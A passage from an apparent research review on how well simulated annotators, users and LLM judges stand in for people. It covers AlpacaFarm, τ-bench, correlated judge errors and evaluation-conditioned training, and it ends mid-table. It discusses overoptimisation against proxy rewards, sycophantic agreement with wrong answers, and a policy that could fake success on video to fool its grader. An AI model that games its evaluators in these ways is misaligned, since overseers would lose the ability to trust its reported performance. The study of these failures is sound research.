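The 0.98 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because almost any sensible evaluator would put GPT-4 first and the raw LLaMA model last. Dubois and colleagues also give the correlation for the six models they trained themselves. Only the two SFT models swap places between the human and simulated rankings, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. A random ranking would do this well 0.8% of the time, since only 6 of the 720 possible orders either match the human order or differ from it by swapping two neighbours.

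The two SFT models were not trained on preferences, so their results test only the simulated judges, not the simulated training labels. The other four methods rank in the same order in both columns, which a random ordering would do 1 time in 24, or about 4% of the time.

The simulator is therefore unlikely to have matched the human ranking by luck, but a much cruder evaluator might also have matched it. When people supplied the labels, average response length was up to about 680 characters for the policies trained with PPO, 680 for best-of-128, at most about 525 for expert iteration and 370 for FeedME. A program that preferred the longer response would have ranked expert iteration third and FeedME last. People and simulated annotators both favoured length, choosing the longer response 62% and 64% of the time respectively. Four methods are too few to tell whether the two rankings matched because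 of the quality of the responses or their length.

Some of the simulated gaps are also too small to be reliable, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. PPO's lead over best-of-1024 was 1.8 points in simulation and 4.4 points with human raters. FeedME finished 0.1 points behind the starting model in simulation, but 6.4 points behind it with human raters.

Dubois and colleagues also selected methods and raters in ways that made agreement easier to achieve. They never tested two further methods with people because those methods did badly during development, so the experiment could not have revealed whether the simulator had wrongly rejected either one. They chose 16 crowdworkers from a pool of 34 based on how well they agreed with the researchers, then dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. This person may well have been careless, but removing people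 who disagree with GPT-4 makes the panel more like the simulator.

The best training settings did not carry over from simulated to human feedback as well as the ranking did. PPO's best penalty for moving away from the starting policy was ten times larger with human labels than with simulated ones, so a researcher who reused the simulated settings might have gotten worse results from PPO than expected. The original ranking holds for methods tuned separately on each kind of feedback.

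### An annotator that agreed with people and misled the researchers

The most informative comparison in AlpacaFarm is between the noisy pool and a single GPT-4 annotator with one fixed prompt. GPT-4 alone seemed good enough when judged by its agreement with people. It matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker.

Dubois and colleagues then tested the effect of optimising harder. With human labels and human judges, the win rate rose and then fell, the same overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had found with a gold reward model. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but when GPT-4 alone supplied both the labels and the final judgments, win rates never fell. Best-of-1024 also looked much better than PPO under GPT-4, whereas people had ranked PPO higher. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have chosen the wrong method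 and trained for too long.

GPT-4 differed from people mainly in consistency. Dubois and colleagues measured inconsistency as the share of annotations that differed from the majority vote of three other annotations from the same source.

| Source of annotations | Inconsistency |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13, no coin tosses | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, with coin tosses | 0.43 |

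A proxy reward model trained on consistent labels makes few mistakes about GPT-4's preferences, so the policy has little to exploit. Inconsistent labels are harder to learn and lead to more mistakes, which the policy exploits if it is optimised hard enough. Coste and colleagues' experiments with clean and noisy labels fit this explanation.

Most of the overoptimisation came from randomly reversing labels. GPT-4 alone produced overoptimisation with this noise, while the pool of 13 simulated annotators without it did not. Dubois and colleagues tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation. They therefore tuned the simulator to reproduce a known effect, which is weaker evidence for the simulator than predicting the effect would be. Producing overoptimisation also took more inconsistency than the crowdworkers showed.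 This may mean that human errors harm a reward model in ways that random reversals don't, for instance because people err more on some kinds of pairs than on others.

Finally, they asked people to judge policies trained with PPO on each source of labels.

| Source of training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Pool of 13, with coin tosses | 43% |

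The simulator that best reproduced training on human feedback produced the worst policy. PPO raised the win rate by ten points in simulation, but people liked the resulting policy no better than the starting model. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the policy invented a Roman town called "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A simulator for comparing methods has to include the noise that makes human labels hard to learn from, but that noise should be left out when the goal is to train a usable model. AlpacaFarm's good result on rankings is therefore not evidence for releasing a policy trained on its labels.

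All of these results come from one small base model answering simple, single instructions. Later work mostly uses longer conversations, which require more of the simulator.

### When the simulator plays the user

An evaluator that compares two finished responses can only misjudge which is better. A simulated user also writes one side of the conversation, so it affects what the assistant does. An assistant can then look good because its user was easy to deal with.

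Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulated user in training affects an assistant's work with people. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had written to chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation to provide the reward.

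Next, 283 people worked on writing tasks, such as a blog post or personal statement, with two assistants side by side. They chose the response they preferred at each turn, for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing model.

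Suh and colleagues also scored all three assistants in conversations with each simulator.

| Conversation partner | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model (score out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator (score out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People (win rate against untrained) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

No row reverses the order of the assistants, but the sizes of the differences between them vary by evaluator. When the role-playing model is the evaluator, training on role-play appears to improve the assistant by 20 points, but people noticed no improvement. The same evaluator scores the two trained assistants only 0.2 points apart, although people noticed a difference. Someone testing with the role-playing model would conclude that training with it works as well as training with the simulator fine-tuned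 on human data. The fine-tuned simulator does show the difference between the two trained assistants, but it also shows a 12-point gain from role-play training that people did not notice.

The human study covers only writing, where the choice of simulator probably matters most. On WildBench, an automated benchmark built from real conversations, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest for creative writing and not significant for mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics and coding depends more on how well an assistant solves the problem than on how it deals with the user.

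In their experiments, a larger simulator helped only when it had learned from real users. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 68% to 75%. Replacing the role-playing model with newer and larger ones brought no significant gain on WildBench. However, language models judged this comparison of simulator sizes, and nobody has repeated it with people.

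### Why simulated users are easy customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and had 31 language models play them in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

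The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise finds that simulated users are more polite than people and ask more questions.

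Four models built to imitate people gave success rates below the human figure of 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism. So even if one of them had matched the human figure, that would not have shown that it imitated people well.

A simulator can inflate success rates without changing how agents rank. The people in this study dealt with only one agent, so the results cannot show whether the ranking would change. It could if some agents handle vague requests much better than others. Suppose Agent A handles 90% of clear requests and 40% of vague ones, while Agent B handles 80% and 70%. If one in ten simulated requests is vague, A completes 85% of tasks and B completes 79%. If half of people's requests are vague, A completes 65% and B 75%. The simulator overrates A by 20 points and B by only 4, which is enough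 to reverse the ranking. The risk of a reversal is greatest when one of the methods being compared teaches an agent to handle confused or impatient customers.

Simulated users also filled in the survey that people completed after each conversation. On a three-level scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, but it rated the agent slightly lower for completing the task. The benchmark's programmed reward, which checks the final state of a database, was also a poor substitute for human judgment. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that received no reward, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that did. Some of the disagreement comes from known errors in the benchmark. In other cases the agent correctly refused a request that broke company policy, which a single pass-or-fail mark cannot distinguish from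 completing the request.

In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, annotators saw pairs of conversations and picked the simulated user as the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A simulated user can pass this test and still react to assistants differently from people, because some differences show up only across many conversations.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared how often real users and a GPT-based simulator push back against an assistant. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of their replies when the assistant had challenged their position and in 8.2% when it had endorsed it. The simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right than real users' did. After a challenge, the simulator disputed the assistant 21% of the time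 when the assistant was right and 49% when it was wrong, compared with 19% and 24% for real users.

Suppose a researcher compares a method that makes assistants agreeable with one that makes them frank, and counts pushback from users as a sign of dissatisfaction. Real users would favour the agreeable assistant, while this simulator would favour whichever one was right more often. The simulator's ranking may be more useful for some purposes, but it would not match the human ranking. Not all simulators have this problem. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted to challenges and endorsements much as real users did, so a researcher needs to check the specific simulator in use.

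### Ranking assistants with user profiles

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and human ratings of nine assistants. They paid 107 crowdworkers to hold 909 conversations with the assistants, to solve a mathematics problem or write a document. The crowdworkers rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the conversations.

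Agreement between simulated and human ratings can be measured for single conversations or for each assistant's average score. Dou and colleagues focus on a level in between, dividing each assistant's conversations by problem difficulty or document type to form 27 groups. The rank correlation across groups was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when they gave the simulator a profile of each user, covering habits such as message length and how the person gave feedback.

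They also had the GPT-4o rater score the original human conversations, and its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the user as well as the rater therefore made the match worse, especially for documents. A simulator's accuracy at rating human conversations overstates its accuracy when it also plays the user.

Even 0.77 probably overstates how well the simulator ranks assistants. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the human conversation the simulator was meant to reproduce, so a profile describing how a user gave feedback might reveal something about how well the conversation went. The 27 groups also differ in difficulty as well as in assistant, so an evaluator that only recognised hard problems could achieve some correlation without telling the assistants apart.

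For documents, human ratings gave little basis for ranking the assistants, because people rated all of them similarly except the two Phi-3 models. Simulated ratings of a larger set of 18 assistants had a similar pattern. Seventeen scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for their handling of the conversation, and Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57. Individual users are also hard to predict. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the conversation differed by more than a point in 42% of cases, and in those cases no simulator can agree with both people.

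### A method that improved only on synthetic data

A method can also appear to work in simulation but achieve almost nothing on human data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe an example from Stanford's HumanLM project, which trains models to respond as real people would. One prompt was a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics were ruining readers' lives. Language models tended to weigh both sides. With more careful prompting, they tended to pick a side, but for much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the post, wrote about their feelings, or argued that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

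Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same algorithm and amount of computing. The reward, which measured how closely the model's response resembled the recorded one, rose steadily on synthetic data but barely changed on real data.

To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable each kind of response was to Qwen3-8B, a model that had not seen either dataset. GPT-4o-mini's responses were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while human responses were less predictable and much more varied. They conclude that training on synthetic text mostly teaches a model to stay within a range that language models already share.

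The reward may explain part of the result. If people would answer the same post in many different ways, even a perfect imitation of the population would rarely resemble the one answer on record. The flat curve therefore doesn't mean that real responses are useless for training. Suh and colleagues got their best assistant from a simulator fine-tuned on real messages with ordinary supervised learning. Wu and Khatua tested only one algorithm, so their experiment doesn't compare methods, but it shows that a large gain in simulation can shrink to almost nothing on human data.

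### Agreement on items, scores and rankings

A simulated evaluator can agree with people about single items (such as which of two responses is better), about scores (such as a win rate), or about the ranking of methods. Whether one kind of agreement implies the others depends on the direction of the evaluator's errors.

How often an evaluator agrees with people does not determine whether it ranks methods as they do. Suppose people prefer Method A's responses to a baseline's 60% of the time and Method B's 50% of the time. An evaluator that reversed people's preferences on a random quarter of items would give A a win rate of 55% and B a win rate of 50%, which understates A's score but preserves the ranking. Now suppose people compare A and B directly and prefer A on 52 of 100 prompts. A second evaluator agrees with them on 95 of the prompts, but all five of its errors favour B, so it ranks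 B above A by 53 to 47.

*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which errors did not change a ranking. The researchers, at NVIDIA, used five policies to control robot arms in thousands of tasks, such as putting a marker in a cup. The language model Gemini 3 Flash watched video frames of each attempt and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the marker. Each yes added to the policy's score. People then checked the model's 1,454 answers for 525 of the attempts.

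The grader agreed with people on 90.7% of the answers, but a grader that always answered no would have agreed on about 82%, because the robots failed at most of the steps. Sandhu and colleagues report that only 66.7% of the grader's yes answers were right, and that it recognised 94.5% of the completed steps. Together, these figures imply that the grader wrongly marked about 121 steps as completed and missed only 14 completed steps.

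Because nearly all the errors favoured the robots, every policy's score fell when people corrected them. The order of the five policies stayed the same. There are 120 ways to order five policies, so a random ranking would match perfectly less than 1% of the time. (The reported p-value of 0.017 is 2 in 120, because it also counts a perfect reversal.)

This audit tests only the grader, because people answered the same questions about the same videos. Sandhu and colleagues also compared their ranking with results from a separate set of 20 tasks that people set up and graded. The rank correlation was 0.90, with one pair of policies swapped. Those two had nearly equal ScaleEvals scores, 1456 and 1453 on a scale like chess ratings, each with an error of about 16 points. The task-by-task results suggest a slightly worse match. They average 41% for the policy π0.5, not the 45% in the main table,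 which would put it behind GR00T N1.7 at 44%. This second swap would lower the correlation to 0.80.

π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 also have different strengths. In a further test, π0.5 did better at placing objects and GR00T N1.7 at rotating them. Their order can therefore depend on the mix of tasks even when the grader makes no mistakes, so a simulated ranking and a human one are comparable only if both use a similar mix.

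The grader's leniency did little harm here because the policies differed widely, with average task progress ranging from 15.5% to 38.5%, and because none had trained against this grader. A policy trained against it could learn to make a failed grasp look successful on video, as Christiano and colleagues' robot hand did. The grader's errors would then favour that policy, and the ranking could change.

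## Do simulated evaluators make independent errors?

A single grader, like the one Sandhu and colleagues audited, can err in the same direction on many questions. The usual remedy is to average several evaluators' ratings and hope that their errors cancel. This works less well the more of the error they share.

### What averaging leaves behind

As before, f = h + c, where h is the average human score and c the common error. Let u_i(x) be evaluator i's individual error, including any random noise. Then

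rating by evaluator i = h(x) + c(x) + u_i(x)

average of k ratings = h(x) + c(x) + [u_1(x) + ... + u_k(x)] / k

Averaging leaves c(x) untouched and shrinks only the individual errors. If these average zero, have equal variance, and are independent of c and of one another, the error of the panel's average has variance

Var(c) + Var(u) / k

as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive. Suppose Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 3. One evaluator's error has a variance of 4. Averaging nine evaluators reduces it to 1.33 and averaging a thousand to 1.003, but no panel can get below 1.

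The amount of disagreement within a panel does not reveal an error that its evaluators share. If the ratings of k evaluators contain a shared error c and independent individual errors u, their expected spread around their average is Var(u) × (k − 1)/k, which does not depend on c. Evaluators who share a serious error can therefore agree almost perfectly.

More data doesn't help either. Afrin and Shihab prove that ratings alone cannot identify the common error c, because adding any function g to the human score h and subtracting it from c leaves every rating unchanged. For example, suppose all the evaluators give a long answer 8 and a short one 6. People might give the same scores, in which case c is zero, or they might give both answers 6, in which case c is 2 for the long answer. The evaluators' ratings are identical in both cases, however many are collected.

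Researchers can get around this limit by measuring h with human labels or by making an assumption about c. *CARE* (2026) makes such an assumption, using a statistical model in which hidden factors such as verbosity and formality influence all the judges. But researchers can't tell from the ratings whether people also value length, so how well the model separates h from c depends on how accurate the assumption is.

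Using a stronger model to measure h is risky. Any error in the stronger model's score enters the estimated error of every judge, so the judges appear to share an error. If the stronger model makes the same mistakes as the judges, the comparison won't detect them.

### The effective number of judges

Let r be the average correlation between two evaluators' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall together exactly. A panel of k evaluators is then worth

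effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the number of evaluators with uncorrelated errors whose average would be equally accurate. In the example above, r is the common share of the variance, 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so the average of nine evaluators is as accurate as that of 9/3 = 3 with uncorrelated errors. As k grows, the formula approaches k/(kr), or 1/r, so adding evaluators to this panel could never make its average more accurate than that of four with uncorrelated errors.

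| Evaluators | r = 0.1 | r = 0.391 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 7.80 | 2.44 | 1.05 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 2.56 | 1.05 |

The middle column uses a correlation measured by Kohli (2026) in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

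All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on about 0.04. Just over half of the wrong answers on the 51 items were "contradiction", although people chose that label for only 16.5% of the full set.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Even when all the judges agreed, they were wrong on 29 of 319 items.

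Some items are hard for everyone, which would produce correlated errors even if the judges had nothing else in common. To test whether this explained the correlation, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of it. The effective number was also between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other language tasks and on a set of paired chatbot responses. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number slightly, to 1.94.

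*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, which is less crude than counting answers as right or wrong when people disagree among themselves. It then calculates how many randomly chosen people would estimate the human shares equally well. On the task Kohli used, a panel of 32 models had a squared error of 0.197. The expected error is 0.227 for two people and 0.151 for three, so the panel was worth about 2.3 people. It was worth 3.8 and 3.4 people on the two other language tasks. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raises the three figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A different panel of 32 models, judging whether online comments were toxic, was worth only 1.5 people.

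### Why mixing model families helps so little

Adding copies of the same model is the least useful way to enlarge a panel. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built panels by sampling one model several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs designed to mislead judges, the error correlation within a panel was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% for one copy, 47.5% for three and 48.2% for five.

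Those three figures are a poor test of voting, because if a judge is right less than half the time, a majority vote among independent copies of it should be even less accurate. A comparison across all the single-model juries is a better test. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that used the measured correlation were wrong by 0.8.

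Juries from different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The researchers stress that all the jurors had the same prompt, but they did not test whether different prompts would have helped. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing the order of the answer options for one judge at a time. The judge often changed its answers, but in 86 of 91 cases its errors remained more correlated with the panel's than if it had changed answers at random at the same rate. In 37 cases the correlation increased.

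Model family is a weak guide to which models make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate model from each company reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93.

Accuracy seems to matter more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. They compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong, so that two accurate models would not seem alike just because both often answered correctly.

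| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5.5 percentage points more of its wrong answers with other models, while two models from the same company shared only 2.2 points more.

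They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because a quirk in the human ratings would count as an error shared by all 20 models. Li and colleagues demonstrated this effect by estimating the human answer from 5 labels per item instead of 100. With the models' answers unchanged, one measure of their panel's diversity fell from 4.2 to about 3.4.

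Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with accuracy using a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time by chance. If they agree 88% of the time, their similarity is about 0.36. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. A study that replaces its simulated evaluators with more accurate ones may therefore have a less varied panel.

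Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. This is probably because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

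### Errors that people share

People don't err independently either. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and treated them as a panel, which was as informative as 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent raters on the three language tasks. These figures imply error correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

This comparison favours people because it treats the majority answer from the same population as correct. A mistake that most people make therefore counts as the right answer and cannot appear as a shared error. The labels also came from a pool rather than from ten identifiable people, which removes any habit that a particular person brings to every item.

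Detecting an error that most people share requires a standard other than their agreement. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written to different levels of quality. The lawyers chose the better document 66.9% of the time, and agreed with the majority of their colleagues on 66.2% of judgments. But the better documents were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse document to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better document.

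The paper notes that this is not necessarily a bias, because careful legal work often needs more words. The estimate also assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it.

A preference for longer documents can count as an error if the simulator is meant to identify the better document, since people and a faithful simulator could both be wrong in the same way. But if the simulator is meant to predict what people prefer, that preference belongs in h, and a simulator without it would be wrong.

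### How far the two kinds of error overlap

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among language models, among people, and between the two groups. Five models and three people each rated the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Of the three rating criteria, task quality had checkable requirements, while the other two were more subjective.

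The last column below estimates how closely the pattern shared by the judges' ratings matches the pattern shared by the people's ratings. It is the judge–person correlation divided by the square root of the product of the other two correlations, a standard correction for noise in individual ratings. A value of 1 would mean that the judges had no shared error beyond a difference in scale.

| Criterion | Judge–judge | Person–person | Judge–person | Match between shared parts |
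|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but what they agreed on was partly different from what people agreed on. The first column alone does not show this difference.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these judges would match a person on the subjective criteria, but their own extrapolation is more favorable to the judges. Converted to correlations with the average of two people's ratings, it gives an unlimited panel 0.40 for acceptable language and 0.43 for hallucinations, compared with 0.43 and 0.44 for one additional person. On task quality, the panel reaches 0.64 and the person 0.55. The extrapolation rests on only five judges, but it suggests that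 a large panel can be about as useful as one human rater even when the judges share substantial error.

More specific tests show which preferences models and people share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs overall. Reward models disagreed least on lists and similar formatting, at about 15% of pairs, and disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. Prompted language models chose the more flattering response 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

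Human and simulated annotators share a preference for longer responses only up to a point. Dubois and colleagues found that both groups chose the longer response at nearly the same rate, but they could still have disagreed on individual comparisons. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, both people and GPT-4o tended to prefer the longer response when the difference in length was moderate. When the difference was very large, people tended to prefer the shorter one. GPT-4o also favoured whichever response came second, while people did not. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models' preference for length differed from that of human annotators.

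### What a varied-looking panel is worth

When a study derives all its evaluators from one function, they all share the whole of c by construction. If Var(c) is 1 and the individual biases have a variance of 0.25, r is 0.8, and a hundred evaluators are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones. This applies to studies that create many annotators by varying one reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* did with teams of 100.

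A researcher can raise the effective number by adding noise to each evaluator's judgments. If the individual variance rises to 9, r falls to 0.1 and the same hundred evaluators count as 9.2 independent ones. But their average now has an error variance of 1.09, which is higher than that of f alone. The extra evaluators only cancel noise that the researcher added. Noise was useful in AlpacaFarm, but it adds no new opinion about which output is better. For a panel like this, the effective number is informative only if it is calculated before the noise is added.

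Counting simulated votes as independent also makes results look too precise. Suppose a hundred evaluators compare two methods on 500 prompts and nearly always agree. If the win rate is near 50%, treating the 50,000 votes as independent gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The correct figure is close to 2.2, because the votes amount to only about 500 independent results. Neither figure includes c, so the true human win rate could lie well outside either margin of error.

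Using agreement between judges to filter training data is no safer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests a method that trains on the combined scores of several judges and discards the responses they disagree on most. According to the paper, this filter leaves shared biases in place and could discard a response in which only one judge correctly spotted a safety problem.

Choosing a panel's judges for their differences works better than adding more judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. On all four datasets, some replacement made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. But finding those replacements required human labels, because the judges' answers alone do not show when the judges agree on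 a wrong answer.

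## What success with an unseen simulated evaluator shows

Researchers can train a policy with some simulated evaluators and test it with a held-out one, meaning one that they didn't use in training. This is cheaper than collecting human labels. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this design to image generators. The training reward comes from a program that reads the text in an image to judge whether the image satisfies the prompt. The researchers use other scorers only for the test, to distinguish real improvement from exploitation of the training reward. In a much smaller human check, one of the researchers compared images for 30 prompts, which is enough to measure a win rate only to within about 18 percentage points.

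A policy that has learned only the quirks of its training evaluator should do badly with an evaluator that lacks them, so success with a held-out evaluator is evidence that the policy has learned something more general. How general depends on how much the two evaluators differ.

### Three distances

As before, let evaluator i's rating be h + c + u_i, where h is the average human score, c the common error and u_i the individual error. Training on evaluator i can raise any of the three. A held-out evaluator j shares h and c, but training had no reason to raise its individual error u_j. On average, then,

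gain with evaluator i = gain in h + gain in c + gain in u_i

gain with evaluator j = gain in h + gain in c

Suppose a policy gains ten points with evaluator i, of which four come from h, three from errors that evaluator j shares, and three from errors specific to i. The policy will then gain seven points with j and four with people. Comparing the two evaluators' scores is enough to identify the three points specific to i, but not to detect that three of the remaining seven are also spurious.

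How much error the evaluators share depends on where the held-out one comes from.

| Held-out evaluator | Example | What a success supports | Faults the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same function with a new setting | A suggestibility of 0 after training on 0.5 to 1.5 | The policy copes with the kind of variation the researcher programmed | Any fault in the function itself |
| A different model | GPT-5 mini after training on Qwen 3 32B's scores | The gain isn't a quirk of one model | Any fault the two models share |
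| A person | A contractor who supplied no training labels | Similar people would like the policy's outputs on similar tasks | Mistakes that most such people make |

A new persona for the same language model belongs in the first row, because the model doing the judging hasn't changed.

### Training with a description of the evaluator

Harris and colleagues use the shortest of these distances for an ambitious purpose. They want a policy to behave as if a better evaluator than any they have were checking its work. Evaluation-conditioned training has three steps:

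- Attach a label to each training prompt that describes how the evaluator will give feedback on it.
- Vary the evaluator and the label together, so that the policy learns to fit its behaviour to the label.
- In deployment, use a label that describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

The method relies on accurate descriptions of feedback being easier to produce than feedback that captures what developers want. For example, a developer can truthfully write that a rater had 45 seconds and no answer key, even if no rater with unlimited time is available.

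In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct receives a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, which is wrong about half the time. It must reply "You are correct" or "You are incorrect". The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s.

| | Model tells the user "correct" | Model tells the user "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User is wrong | s | 1 |

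In training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The label gave s as a percentage of 1.5, so training labels ranged from 33% to 100%. The test used a label of 0%, for an evaluator with s = 0, which gives no reward for agreeing with a wrong sum.

The reward table suggests that this is a smaller step beyond training than it sounds. If the user is right, agreeing always earns the most reward. If the user is wrong, agreeing earns s and correcting the user earns 1, so honesty earns the most whenever s is below 1. In half the training examples, s was already below 1. Agreeing with a wrong sum lowers the reward by 0.25 at s = 0.75 and by 1 at s = 0, but the best answer is the same. A policy could earn the highest possible reward in training by checking the sum whenever the label was below 67% and agreeing otherwise. The same rule would give a perfect score on the test, so training had already rewarded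 every answer needed in the unseen range.

The table also helps explain the results of the two comparison models, one trained without labels and the other with shuffled labels that no longer matched the evaluator. Neither model had information about s, so only the average of s mattered, which is exactly 1. Agreeing with a wrong sum therefore received the same average reward as correcting it, and training did not steer these models away from agreeing.

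| Model | Wrongly agrees with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
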